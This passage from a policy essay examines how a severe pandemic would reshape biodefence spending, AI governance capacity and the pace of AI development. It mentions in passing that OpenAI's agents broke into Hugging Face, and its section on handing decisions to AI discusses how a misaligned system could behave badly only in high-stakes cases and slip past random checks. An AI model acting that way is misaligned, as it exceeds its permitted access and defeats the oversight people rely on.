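| People approved to work with select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 | Up 24% |

The number of laboratories probably exaggerates the growth in access, because an institution could count a suite of rooms as one laboratory or as several. The number of approved people is a better measure, and it rose much less. However, laboratories that held no select agents did not have to register, and officials did not know how many there were. GAO also found that no federal agency was responsible for deciding how many high-containment laboratories the country needed or for assessing their combined risk. GAO later dated the start of the growth to the 1990s, so the letters were not its only cause.

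### An attack from inside biodefence

Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters, worked on anthrax vaccines at the army's main biodefence laboratory. The FBI suggested that he wanted to revive support for his research. If the FBI was right, someone inside the biodefence programme carried out the attack, and the government responded by giving such programmes much more money and staff. In 2002, years before the FBI named Ivins, the AIDS research advocacy organisation Treatment Action Group mentioned speculation that a research insider had sent the letters to alert the country to bioterrorism, and remarked that, if so, the attacker had been "astonishingly successful".

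Scientific American reports that Keith Rhodes, GAO's chief technologist, told Congress in October 2007 that "we are at greater risk today" of an epidemic because laboratories had multiplied without proper oversight. As a rough estimate, if every approved person were equally likely to carry out an attack, the 24% increase in approved staff would mean 24% more expected insider attacks. Better vetting would have to lower the risk per person by about a fifth to offset that increase. Nobody knows whether it did, because by 2009 nobody had evaluated the new programmes for checking staff reliability.

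The FBI's case against Ivins remains unproven. If the FBI was wrong, the argument loses its main example of an insider attack, though laboratory accidents would still be a concern. Even if the FBI was right, the boom did not cause that attack, because Ivins had access to anthrax before it began. Nearly twenty years after Rhodes's warning, nobody has traced an epidemic to one of the new American laboratories. That is only mildly reassuring, since such an epidemic would be rare but could kill millions.

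A reading list from the Center for Global Security Research (2026) describes two opposing views among specialists about the danger from laboratories and state research. Robert Kadlec argues that governments should treat the spread of high-containment laboratories and secretive state research as a security problem. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus reply that advances in biotechnology do not automatically lead countries to start weapons programmes. But after an engineered pandemic, governments would be inclined to suspect each other's new laboratories, including those that only made vaccines.

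### What COVID-19 money built, and the later cuts

In response to COVID-19, the US government spent more than $10 billion on its vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, and the first vaccines were in use less than a year after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The CDC also set up a national system to detect the virus in sewage. By the end of Joe Biden's term, the White House had a biosecurity team of as many as 30 people, according to former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

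Much of this did not last. The Trump administration removed the entire staff of the White House pandemic office, then revived it in the spring of 2026 as Ebola spread in Africa. *American Biodefense*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (Friedrichs 2026), finds that the president sought in his 2026 budget to cut $3.4 billion from about $30.3 billion of existing biodefence funding. (That total uses a much broader definition than Sell and Watson's, so spending did not necessarily quadruple.) The health department also stopped funding research on mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines.

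Friedrichs ran the pandemic office under Biden and so is not a neutral judge of its closure. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* points out that presidents have organised this work in different ways for a century, and that the administration moved pandemic preparedness into the National Security Council. But reorganisation does not explain the budget cuts. For 2027, the president asked for $654 million for BARDA, the agency that develops drugs and vaccines for emergencies, down from $1,050 million. About a quarter of the difference would move to another budget line for salaries, according to the *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* from ASPR, the preparedness agency that oversees BARDA.

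In July 2026, federal health agencies estimated that they would need $53.5 billion over the next three years to prepare for emergencies, compared with $20 billion if funding stayed flat (CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*). BARDA's share would be $33.2 billion. The estimate ignores competing priorities (ASPR 2026), so it is closer to a wish list than a plan. After a pandemic, though, Congress would probably start from such a list, much as it tends to start from existing bills.

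A pandemic would probably produce another spending boom, but these two cases do not show how long it would last. Annual spending stayed roughly level for a decade after the anthrax letters, while parts of the COVID-19 effort had ended within five years. Fear of a deliberate enemy may explain some of the difference. If so, spending would probably last longer after a proven attack than after a pandemic of disputed origin.

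### AI in biodefence in 2026

AI is already used in most stages of biodefence, but the results are uneven. Detection may be the weakest stage. BioWatch, the American network of air monitors introduced after the anthrax letters, tests for a short list of known agents, and the government last updated it in 2011. Friedrichs wants to replace it with a system that sequences genetic material in sewage and samples from travellers, which could reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security also say new technology is forcing them to rethink detection (Graham (2026), in *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say*).

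AI could help by finding unusual sequences in enormous datasets, though AI agents are not yet reliable at analysing engineered genomes. Better software would not make up for missing samples. Friedrichs reports that American withdrawal from the WHO reduced the international samples available to the United States by 60%. Some public health offices also still share data by fax.

Protein design has improved much more. Kaelber writes that in 2022 about one in a thousand proteins designed to attach to a chosen target worked, and by 2025 about half did. Antibodies and many vaccines depend on this kind of binding. The Pentagon is using AI to analyse billions of small changes to antibodies to respond to new variants of the coronavirus. But the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* stresses that AI's predictions remain uncertain until laboratory tests and clinical trials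 confirm them, and AI has done much less to shorten clinical trials.

AI has been used both to find a weakness in the screening of DNA orders and to help repair it. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft reported that they had used AI to design thousands of altered versions of known toxins, and that existing screening software missed many of them. They worked with the software's makers on a patch, after which the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. Because the patched tools still missed about 3%, DNA suppliers have reason to check customers as well as sequences. The researchers never made the toxins, and they restricted access to the most sensitive data.

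AI companies have begun to support some of this work. OpenAI is preparing to give officials access to Rosalind, its version of GPT for biological defence. In late 2025 it also backed two biodefence start-ups, Valthos and Red Queen Bio, in funding rounds of $30 million and $15 million. These sums are small compared with BARDA's budget, but larger amounts may be moving to the military. Under the U.S. Department of War's *Interagency Agreement* with NIH, defence officials will use money transferred from NIH to award contracts for drugs, tests and protective equipment. Senior Democrats accuse the Pentagon of trying to "siphon" billions of dollars from medical research (Law360's *Lawmakers Say DOD To Divert NIH Funds For Defense Budget*). If the military ran such research, foreign governments would find it harder to believe that the work was purely defensive.

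### Which measures have the most spillover

The table ranks eight kinds of measure by how much danger they add, from least to most. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these effects on a common scale.

| Measure | Dangerous knowledge | Access to pathogens | General AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks, air filtration and germicidal light | Almost none | None | None |
| Stockpiles of existing drugs and vaccines | Very little | Very little | None |
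| Screening of DNA orders | Little, if lists of dangerous sequences stay secure | None | Little |
| Sequencing of sewage and travellers' samples | Little | Little | Little |
| Vaccine and antibody design | Some | Some, because testing may need live pathogens | Some |
| Data sets on what pathogens' genes do | A lot | Some | Some |
| Biological design models | A lot | None directly | Some |
| Threat characterisation | A lot | A lot | Little |

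Physical protection is at the top because it works on particles in the air, whatever pathogen they carry. An engineer who improves an air filter learns nothing about making a virus more lethal. In 2022 Ewan Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC, a type of germicidal light that appears to be safe around people, in a room-sized chamber. The light reduced live airborne bacteria by 98% within five minutes. The experiment did not measure infections, and people in a real building sit close together and move around, so the practical benefit could be much smaller.

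Physical defences take time to make and install. Scharfman and Strahle argue that AI will help attackers faster than it helps defenders, because these defences cannot improve as quickly as software. That is a good reason to install them before a pandemic. Afterwards, a government might prefer AI tools because they are available sooner, even though their spillovers are worse.

Stockpiles spread little knowledge but can still worry a rival. The Soviet Union stockpiled vaccines for its own people while secretly making biological weapons. For that reason, a government that suddenly bought enough vaccine for its whole population might appear to be preparing an attack. It could reduce that suspicion by offering doses to other countries.

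The measures near the bottom of the table are dangerous because they can supply what an attacker lacks. Data sets that connect a pathogen's genes to their effects can be used to train models to design treatments, but could also be used to train them to design harmful changes. In August 2026, the journal Science published work in which researchers used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Such viruses could treat infections that resist antibiotics, but the result also shows that AI can help create working viruses.

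Threat characterisation means studying, and sometimes making, a possible weapon in order to learn how to defend against it. It can reveal a weakness in time to repair it. But it deliberately creates dangerous knowledge and usually requires a high-containment laboratory, and secrecy makes it look much like a weapons programme to outsiders. It can also cost little. In the 2014 budget request that Sell and Watson studied, the Department of Homeland Security's programme for assessing biological threats was to receive $35 million, about half of one percent of the total for civilian biodefence. Other agencies did similar work, so this is not the full cost. Still, $35 million spent on new pathogens could do more harm than $10 billion spent on air filters, so the size of a biodefence budget is a poor guide to its dual-use effects.

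The agencies' 2026 estimate is weighted towards the middle of the table. BARDA, which mainly develops drugs, vaccines and tests, would get 62% of the money, and the national stockpile about 12%. A government that spent this way after a pandemic would probably create moderate spillovers, and its choices about a few small research programmes could matter more than the rest of the budget.

### Whether access controls would work

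Supporters of biological AI often reply that governments can limit the danger by controlling access and still keep the benefits. A laboratory might have to prove its identity and purpose before downloading a sensitive data set, or might be allowed to use a design model only on the developer's servers. The regulation of select agents gives some evidence of how such controls work. By April 2009, CDC had referred 48 registered institutions and other holders to government investigators for possible violations, and 13 of them had paid fines totalling almost $2 million. The system evidently caught and punished some careless laboratories, but a trusted insider could still pass its checks.

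Checking intent is harder than checking a name or a sequence. Edward You represented the FBI when the government wrote its 2010 guidance on DNA orders. In *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), he recalls that the group writing the guidance needed to know what people were ordering and why, and did much better on the first question. He would now also invite people who understand logistics and customer-supplier relationships. Design models pose the same difficulty, because a scientist working on a vaccine and an attacker may make similar requests.

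Regulators also have to decide which models to control. The usual shortcut is to measure the computing power used in training, but NTI's *Risky Business* explains that a specialised biological model can be dangerous even when trained with far less computing power than a chatbot. Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump later revoked, tried to allow for this by setting the reporting threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than for other models. NTI suggests that regulators also consider the kind and amount of biological data used to train a model.

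Much of the relevant data is already public. Three linked databases in the United States, Europe and Japan hold viral genomes from around the world, and nobody could recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Some developers have instead tried to leave dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo 2, an open genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, but other researchers later undid part of that protection. Controls in one country also have little effect on models from another. OpenAI said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the protections that American ones had.

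Controls also hinder honest scientists. Researchers complained that the biology safeguards on Anthropic's most powerful model were too strict, and in August 2026 the company loosened them. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) described a similar tradeoff for laboratories, where licensing and mandatory training might improve security but also slow work on treatments. After a pandemic, people would press officials both to speed up vaccines and to prevent another attack.

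The Belfer Center also proposes controls on physical materials. Suppliers would have to screen all but the shortest DNA orders, a central system would compare orders from different companies, and buyers of sensitive laboratory equipment would need a licence. If controls on information fail, these measures could still stop some attackers who have obtained a dangerous design.

Access controls would work best on data and models that do not exist yet. An agency that funds a new pathogen data set can require secure storage before anyone collects the first sample, but regulators can do very little once the data are published. A post-pandemic spending boom would therefore give the government unusual influence over biological AI if officials attached conditions at the start, though in a hurry they might not. After the anthrax letters, agencies built laboratories before settling who was in charge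 of them, and auditors were still raising that question eight years later.

### How much the money would speed up general AI

Biodefence money might also speed up the development of general AI, but the sums are small. The agencies' 2026 biodefence estimate comes to about $17.8 billion a year. At the beginning of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year, mostly in data centres for AI. The biodefence estimate is about 2.7% of that.

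Most biodefence money would go to things other than AI, such as trials, factories and supplies. If a tenth of it went to AI, that would be $1.8 billion a year, or about 0.3% of the four companies' planned investment.

A 1918-scale pandemic could lead to a far larger budget. If Congress provided ten times as much, $178 billion a year, and a tenth of it went to AI, that tenth would still equal only 2.7% of the companies' investment. Half the budget would equal about 14%, enough to matter, but a government would be unlikely to spend half its biodefence money on AI while it still needed to make vaccines. The percentages would be higher if the pandemic caused private investment to collapse. In a mass-mortality pandemic, neither the companies' plans nor the government's would be a useful guide to what they actually spent.

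Some biological AI would not advance general AI. A model trained only on protein sequences may be excellent at designing antibodies but useless for writing software. Biodefence spending would help general AI more if the government bought services from companies such as OpenAI, whose biodefence model is a version of its general one. Even then, the money would probably matter less than companies' ability to cite the contracts when arguing that the country needed them to build faster.

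The effect on specialised biology models could be much larger, because that field needs less computing power and attracts less investment. $1.8 billion a year is 40 times the combined funding rounds of the two start-ups that OpenAI backed. A post-pandemic boom is therefore unlikely to change the pace of general AI much by itself, but it could greatly speed up the development of biological design tools, which is among the measures with the worst spillovers.

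## Damage to the institutions that govern AI

Officials can attach safety conditions to biodefence money only if they have the time and knowledge to write them, and a pandemic could leave a government short of both. Governing AI requires skilled officials, outside evaluators who can test companies' models, and legislatures and courts that can make and apply law. It also requires enough public trust for people to accept what these bodies decide, and ways for rival governments to talk. The table estimates how each of these would fare. The entries are judgements, and those in the last column rest on very little evidence.

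| Capacity | COVID-scale | 1918-scale | Mass-mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled officials | Busy elsewhere for months | Many ill or reassigned, some dead | More than one in ten dead, the rest occupied with food and power |
| Independent evaluators | Keep working, mostly from home | Biologists leave to fight the disease | Small teams may collapse |
| Legislatures and courts | Slower, partly remote | Weeks without normal sessions | Rule mainly by decree |
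| Public trust | Falls in some countries, holds in others | Probably falls where governments fail | Unknown |
| Channels between states | Meetings slip by a year or two | Depends on who gets the blame | Leaders have little time for them |

Small teams are especially fragile. If an agency relies on ten specialists who face the same risk of death as everyone else, a pandemic that kills 0.3% of people, roughly the COVID-19 rate, has a 3% chance of killing at least one of them. That chance rises to 26% if the pandemic kills 3% of people, and to 80% if it kills 15%. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, but *Epidemics and Trust* (Aassve, Alfani and colleagues) notes that the 1918 influenza disproportionately killed people aged 15 to 34. A pathogen like that would put AI evaluators at higher risk, because they tend to be young.

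The teams that test AI models for dangerous knowledge could lose their biologists to reassignment sooner than to death, because a health ministry would want those biologists on the first day of an outbreak.

### Legislatures, courts and diplomacy

The 1918 influenza killed about 650,000 Americans, or 0.6% of the population. That loss falls in the lowest of the three bands, but it was enough to stop the House of Representatives from working normally. The House's *Sick Days* recounts how Martin Foster, a congressman and former small-town doctor, asked on 11 October for a bill to create an emergency reserve of doctors. Three days later only 178 members were present, too few to do business. On 15 October the party leaders agreed that nobody would insist on a count, and the House passed the bill with fewer than 50 members in the chamber. Congress finished work on the bill on 27 October, after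 the epidemic had begun to peak in New England.

Any member could have stopped the bill by demanding a count. Two members demanded one, but their colleagues talked them out of it. Opponents of a disputed AI bill would be unlikely to give way so easily. The Supreme Court also closed for most of that month, according to SCOTUSblog, but the country still held its elections on 5 November.

In May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the House began letting absent members vote by proxy and the Supreme Court began hearing arguments by telephone. The House ended proxy voting in January 2023 but could restore it. Deaths would be harder to deal with than absences, because the Constitution requires a special election to fill an empty House seat.

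COVID-19 also delayed diplomacy on dangerous technology. Governments moved the 2020 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to August 2022, and that of the Biological Weapons Convention from 2021 to late 2022. American and Russian inspectors stopped visiting each other's nuclear bases in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the quarrel over Ukraine then kept the visits from ever resuming. If the United States and China ever agreed on visits to AI data centres, a pandemic could end them in the same way.

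The closest evidence on mass mortality comes from the Black Death. England lost around half its people in 1348 and 1349, yet its government went on making law. *The implementation of national labour legislation in England after the Black Death* (Bailey, 2025) describes an ordinance of June 1349, issued while the plague was still spreading, that fixed wages at their old level and barred workers from leaving for better pay. Parliament strengthened it in February 1351, at its first meeting after the plague. The government made no coordinated effort against the disease because it saw its job as keeping order.

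Enforcement failed. The state had very few officials and depended on unpaid local jurors to report offenders. In the early 1350s communities could use some of the fines to offset their taxes, which gave them an incentive to help, but the government ended this arrangement later in the decade. By the early 1370s wages had risen by more than half.

A modern government that lost 15% of its people would have far more staff left than Edward III did, and it could probably still issue an order on AI. Checking compliance would be much harder, because testing a frontier model takes specialists a depleted state could not quickly replace. Edward's ministers concentrated on the shortages that threatened landowners' incomes. Modern ministers would face equally urgent shortages, and AI might seem remote unless people blamed it for the deaths.

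### What epidemics do to trust

If people don't trust official tests, a finding that an AI model is dangerous will change few minds. Distrust may also make a pandemic deadlier. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* found lower mortality where people had more trust in others generally. This is only a correlation, and income inequality could partly explain it.

Nobody ran trust surveys in 1918, so Aassve and his colleagues looked for the influenza's effect on trust in later generations. They used American survey data from 1978 to 2018 on people whose families came from 18 countries. From each person's age and the number of generations the family had been in the United States, they estimated whether the ancestors had left before or after the pandemic. The difference in trust between the two groups was larger for countries that had lost more people. Each additional death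 per thousand inhabitants went with a fall of 1.4 percentage points in the share of descendants who said that most people can be trusted.

At that rate, a country that lost six people in a thousand would lose about eight points of trust. But the estimate cannot apply across the whole 1918-scale band, because 100 deaths per thousand would imply an impossible fall of 140 points. The method also relies on guessed migration dates and assumes that parents pass their attitudes to their children. The First World War is an obvious alternative explanation, though Aassve and colleagues found the largest falls among descendants of people from neutral countries. They suggest that uncensored newspapers there let people see how badly institutions had failed.

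The best evidence on how epidemics affect trust in government comes from many smaller epidemics. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy, 2024) combines surveys of about 750,000 people in 142 countries with records of 47 epidemics and pandemics since 1970. It compares people of different ages in the same country and year to test whether living through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 has a lasting effect. People with the highest exposure at those ages were 5.1 percentage points less likely than people with none to have confidence in their national government, and 7.2 points less likely to believe that elections were honest. They also voted less, but signed more petitions and joined more demonstrations.

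The loss was larger and lasted longer under weak governments, which were also slower to act against COVID-19. Another team found that trust in the state rose more in the parts of West Africa that Ebola hit hardest, particularly where the authorities had responded well. The quality of the response therefore seems to matter at least as much as the disease. Eichengreen and colleagues found no effect on trust in other people, which appears to contradict the 1918 result. But most of the epidemics they studied were tiny compared with the 1918 pandemic, and an epidemic needed only ten deaths to enter the database, so both findings could be right.

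COVID-19 had mixed effects on Americans' trust in science and medicine. The share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 77% in the most recent survey in Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* Among Republicans it dropped 22 points by the end of 2021 and has barely moved since, while 90% of Democrats still have that confidence. *Trust in Physicians and Hospitals During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, based on responses from 443,455 people, reports a much steeper fall, from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Part of the difference is that the second study counted only people with a lot of trust, not those with some.

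COVID-19 cannot explain most of Americans' distrust of the federal government, because the share who trusted it had already fallen from 73% in 1958 to about a quarter by 1980 (Pew Research Center, 2025).

LIfBi's *Political trust in times of crisis* (2025) followed 7,008 people in Germany from 2017 to 2023. Average political trust rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a four-point scale in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic and then fell back. Trust in the police and in newspapers had not recovered by 2023. *Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) found that trust in science in Finland stayed high throughout the first two years of the pandemic. *Trusting Others During a Pandemic*, a Norwegian study, found almost no change in how much people trusted each other after adjusting its sample to match the population. Finland and Norway began with high trust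 and had relatively few deaths early on, so they may be poor guides to how a worse pandemic would affect trust elsewhere.

Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, where distrust was already high before COVID-19 widened the partisan gap. After another pandemic, one party's voters might reject a US regulator's findings whatever the evidence. But distrust would not necessarily help the companies. Americans' confidence in business leaders also fell between 2020 and 2023, and people who trust neither regulators nor companies may still prefer strict rules.

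### The attention argument

Some advocates of a halt to frontier AI worry more about lost time than about lasting damage to institutions. A severe pandemic could occupy governments while AI companies kept working, until it was too late for rules on AI to have much effect.

Suppose transformative AI is five years away and effective rules would take three years of political work, which leaves two years to spare. A pandemic that occupied governments for two and a half years would make the rules six months late. If it also delayed AI by one year, the rules would be ready six months early. The pandemic would make the rules late only if it delayed them by more than the spare time plus any delay to AI.

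A pandemic would leave governments further behind AI developers only if it disrupted government more than AI work. It may disrupt AI work less, because much of the research needs only computers that already exist, staff can do it from home, and a company doesn't need a majority vote to continue. But a severe pandemic could still interrupt the supply of chips, electricity and money, in which case AI companies might lose as much time as governments.

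The time lost to a pandemic also matters only if governments would otherwise have used it well. Federal AI legislation had largely stalled by late 2026 without any pandemic, and if Congress would have spent the next three years deadlocked anyway, an emergency would displace very little useful work.

The argument also assumes that companies may release a model unless an official stops them. That is broadly true in the United States, where a release can go ahead if the official who would have blocked it is off sick. Under an approval system like China's, the same absence would delay the release. A government that expected staff shortages could therefore protect itself by requiring approval before release, although it would face strong pressure to waive the rule for any model that seemed likely to help produce a vaccine.

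COVID-19 gives the argument little support in the lowest band. OpenAI released GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, in mid-2020, but the European Commission also kept working and proposed its AI Act in April 2021. Staff at both could work from home. The argument is more plausible in the 1918-scale band, where legislators might be unable to meet for weeks and then have a damaged economy to repair.

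An exercise at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024 gives some idea of the order in which leaders would address problems. FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024) describes the exercise, in which 24 senior people from government, health, security and technology worked in pairs, playing governments, international bodies and industry groups. In the first round, a new virus that killed a fifth of those it infected had spread from Asia to Europe and Africa, and some scientists suspected it had been engineered. Teams playing poorer countries tried to secure vaccines and protective equipment. The China team complained that unfair distrust of its COVID-19 vaccines had made it harder to work with others. The World Health Organization team joined the team representing AI companies to reassure the public that vaccines designed with AI were safe.

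The second round began seven months later. A vaccine had eased the crisis, an anarchist group had claimed responsibility, and intelligence agencies had established that the group used AI. The discussion turned to preventing misuse only in this round. The United States and European Union teams wanted stricter laboratory security. The AI team argued that the industry should regulate itself and that punitive rules could hold back life-saving work. The team playing the UN disarmament office started an investigation under the secretary-general's procedure, but warned that attribution would be difficult because the attackers had used materials from several countries. FP Analytics mentions no proposal to limit general AI.

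That sequence fits the attention argument, but the organisers had written it into the scenario by revealing AI's part only in the second round. They also removed the hardest problems by having the culprit confess, the vaccine work, and every government remain able to send delegates to a summit. The exercise is better evidence about priorities, because even once AI's role was established, the 24 experienced participants thought first of laboratories, DNA orders and vaccines.

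### Handing decisions to AI

A government that has lost staff might use AI to do their work. This would often be sensible, since having an AI system process benefit claims during an emergency may be much better than leaving them unprocessed. The danger is that officials would give the system work before anyone had checked how it behaves, and would then come to depend on it.

Two episodes from 2020 show how emergencies encourage hasty automation, though neither involved modern AI. After England cancelled school exams, the exam regulator used a statistical formula to adjust teachers' predicted grades and lowered almost 40% of them. Students protested, and the government abandoned the formula within four days of publishing the results. At the end of that year, California stopped payments on about 1.1 million unemployment claims that software had flagged as suspicious, but more than half of the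 claims later proved legitimate.

People noticed both mistakes because they could see their own grades and bank accounts. Mistakes in AI oversight would be less visible. If an agency had lost half its evaluators, it might use one AI model to test another, and a weakness that both models shared could go unnoticed. Checking a random sample of an AI system's decisions would catch common errors but would probably miss rare ones. If the system made 10,000 decisions, five of them disastrous, and the remaining staff reviewed 500 at random, they would have about a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five. If the system were misaligned and behaved badly only when the stakes were high, random checks would offer little protection.

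Officials could also grow used to a system they had accepted as temporary. The US military's Maven system, which uses AI to help find targets, now has an estimated 80,000 users, and some who were sceptical at first have reportedly come to accept it under pressure to work quickly. After a pandemic, a finance ministry would have another reason not to rehire, because the software would cost less than the people it replaced.

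This outcome depends on how deadly the pandemic is and when it occurs. In a COVID-scale pandemic, most officials would survive and could supervise the AI systems they used. A 1918-scale pandemic in the early 2030s, when AI may be able to run much of a government department, is more worrying. In 2027, the same pandemic would leave officials with less capable systems and less reason to trust them with important decisions. Agencies could reduce the risk before a pandemic by testing such systems alongside their staff and specifying which decisions a person must make.

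### When disasters build institutions

Disasters can also leave governments stronger. *Pandemics and Institutions* (Alfani and Murphy, 2020) traces quarantine, isolation hospitals and border health controls back to the Italian cities' response to plague. The cities later replaced their temporary commissions of 1348 with health boards that watched for outbreaks abroad and could act quickly. Venice built the first permanent isolation hospital in 1423.

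Permanent health boards took a long time to build. Alfani and Murphy date the first ones to the late fourteenth century. Maddaluno, in *Public Health in Milan*, thinks Milan's was probably the first. Its duke did not formally establish it until 1534, after another plague in the previous decade. Until then, Milan had appointed officials for each outbreak or for a year at a time, and the founding decree cited their inexperience and confusion in the law. The new board had doctors, finance officials, a judge and its own court. Between plagues it dealt with drains and rotten food, which kept its staff in practice.

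The cities had strong reasons to make the effort, because plague kept coming back and the trade they lived by brought it in. England had the same plague but took no public precautions against it before 1518, though its government gained power in other ways. Palmer (2001), in *English Law in the Age of the Black Death, 1348-1381*, argues that ministers trying to preserve the old social order extended the reach of royal law for centuries. Bailey likewise finds that the failed wage laws established the state's authority to intervene in a national crisis. The 1918 influenza, which faded within about two years, had much less lasting effect on government. Foster's reserve of doctors was a modest first step, and the agency that became the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was not founded until 1946.

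The institutions founded after the Second World War appeared much faster, because governments had planned them during the fighting. American officials had drafted a charter for the United Nations by August 1943 and were already seeking support from both parties in Congress, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *United Nations*. Delegates from 44 states settled the rules of the postwar monetary system at Bretton Woods in July 1944. The United States, which led this work, also had its ministries, factories and cities intact. Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* that powerful states try to build a stable order after major wars, and that what they can build depends on their ability to make commitments and restrain their own power.

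A pandemic would produce no victor with a plan and the means to carry it out. The Italian case might be a closer parallel, but the health boards there developed through generations of repeated disasters, and an AI authority could not wait that long. The best substitute would be an existing organisation that has ordinary work to do and needs only more money and stronger powers when the emergency comes. Governments would still be more likely to strengthen bodies that fight disease, since everyone would have seen the need for them.

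Even the planners of 1945 had much less success controlling the most dangerous new technology of their time. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control nuclear energy, but the Soviet Union objected that the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls were working. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which has far weaker powers than the proposed authority, did not open until 1957, when three countries already had nuclear weapons.

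## How far a pandemic would delay AI development

How much a pandemic slowed AI companies would partly determine whether it left governments behind them. For the AI transition, the delay that matters is how much later AI reaches a given level of ability than it would have without the pandemic, after any catching up. This delay can be much longer or shorter than a temporary halt in work.

In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model, and within a week Astra-class models were using 59% less computing power in the work OpenAI analysed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased use of other models offset about 85% of that fall. The restrictions disrupted work on Astra, but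 the company's researchers found other uses for the chips, so its overall progress may have slowed very little.

### Researchers and the agents that could replace them

AI researchers can mostly work from home, so a COVID-scale pandemic would keep few of them from working for long. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how fast AI becomes able to complete longer tasks. In a version that includes staff, it estimates that halving the growth of computing power would slow this progress by about 45%. This implies that growth in computing power accounts for about 90% of progress in the model and growth in staff for only about 10%. A hiring freeze would therefore slow progress much less than a long chip shortage.

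Losing existing staff would be worse than a hiring freeze. Whitfill and colleagues give about two-thirds of the weight in algorithms research to people and the rest to computing power. On those weights, if 30% of a company's researchers were absent and it kept all its chips, its research effort would fall by about a fifth. The true loss could be larger if the absentees included the only people who understood a particular system.

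AI agents could now do some of the missing work. By mid-August 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, though this measures how long the agents ran, not how much they achieved. Success rates are better evidence. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without any human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

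AI agents would be much better at covering for some absent staff than for others. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. In November, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six leading models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

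A company could not fully solve this by running more agents. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that two research teams doing the same work produce little more than one, because a discovery only needs to be made once. Somebody has to divide the work and combine the results. Agents also use chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments. Agents could probably keep routine research going through several weeks of heavy absence, as long as there were enough healthy senior researchers to direct them.

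### Chips, buildings and electricity

Chip factories need workers on site. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. In 2020, nine of TSMC's 12 factories were in Taiwan. New factories take years to build. TSMC announced one in Arizona in May 2020 and planned to start production there in 2024.

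These factories also rely on specialised suppliers of chemicals, gases and parts. Suppose a factory has 50 suppliers that it cannot quickly replace, and a pandemic gives each an independent 2% chance of shutting down. The chance that at least one shuts down is 64%. If each supplier's chance is 10% instead, the chance of at least one shutdown is over 99%. Stockpiles would help for a while, but they would not replace engineers who had died.

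If chip factories closed, existing chips would keep working, so the industry's computing power would stop growing before it shrank. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If the computing power in use grew at the same rate, a one-year stop in production would leave the industry with 40% of the computing power it would otherwise have had.

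Companies also need data centres to house the chips. A gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, takes around two years to build. Builders and electricians have to work on site, and officials can order them to stop. In March 2020, Boston halted most construction for about two months. A stoppage like that delays new capacity but doesn't affect data centres that are already running.

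Electricity is less likely to fail, because a recession reduces demand and grid operators plan for staff shortages. During the first wave of COVID-19, some of New York's control-room operators lived at their workplaces to avoid infection. A 1918-scale pandemic might cause local shortages, but in a mass-mortality pandemic the grid could lose its repair crews and fuel deliveries. A government would then have to choose between supplying electricity to AI training and supplying it to hospitals or water pumps.

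### Money and customers

Frontier AI development also depends on investors' confidence. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Companies that grow this fast usually need outside money as well as revenue. In early 2020, American share prices fell by about a third in five weeks, then recovered by August with enormous help from the Federal Reserve and Congress. If markets stayed low for two years, AI companies might have to cancel orders for chips and buildings even if their suppliers could still deliver.

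AI companies' revenue could rise or fall. Restaurants that closed and airlines that went bankrupt would stop buying AI services, but an insurer that lost a tenth of its claims staff might buy more. The net effect would depend on how many employers still had money to spend.

The table shows which inputs would probably fail first. The entries are judgements, and the delays assume that governments neither restrict AI by law nor fund an emergency programme to speed it up.

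| Band | Likely to fail first | Likely to keep going | Net delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-scale | Construction, shipping, supplies of cheap chips | Research, advanced chip factories, electricity | A few months at most, or a speed-up |
| 1918-scale | Chip suppliers, construction, private investment | Existing data centres, research assisted by agents | Several months to about two years |
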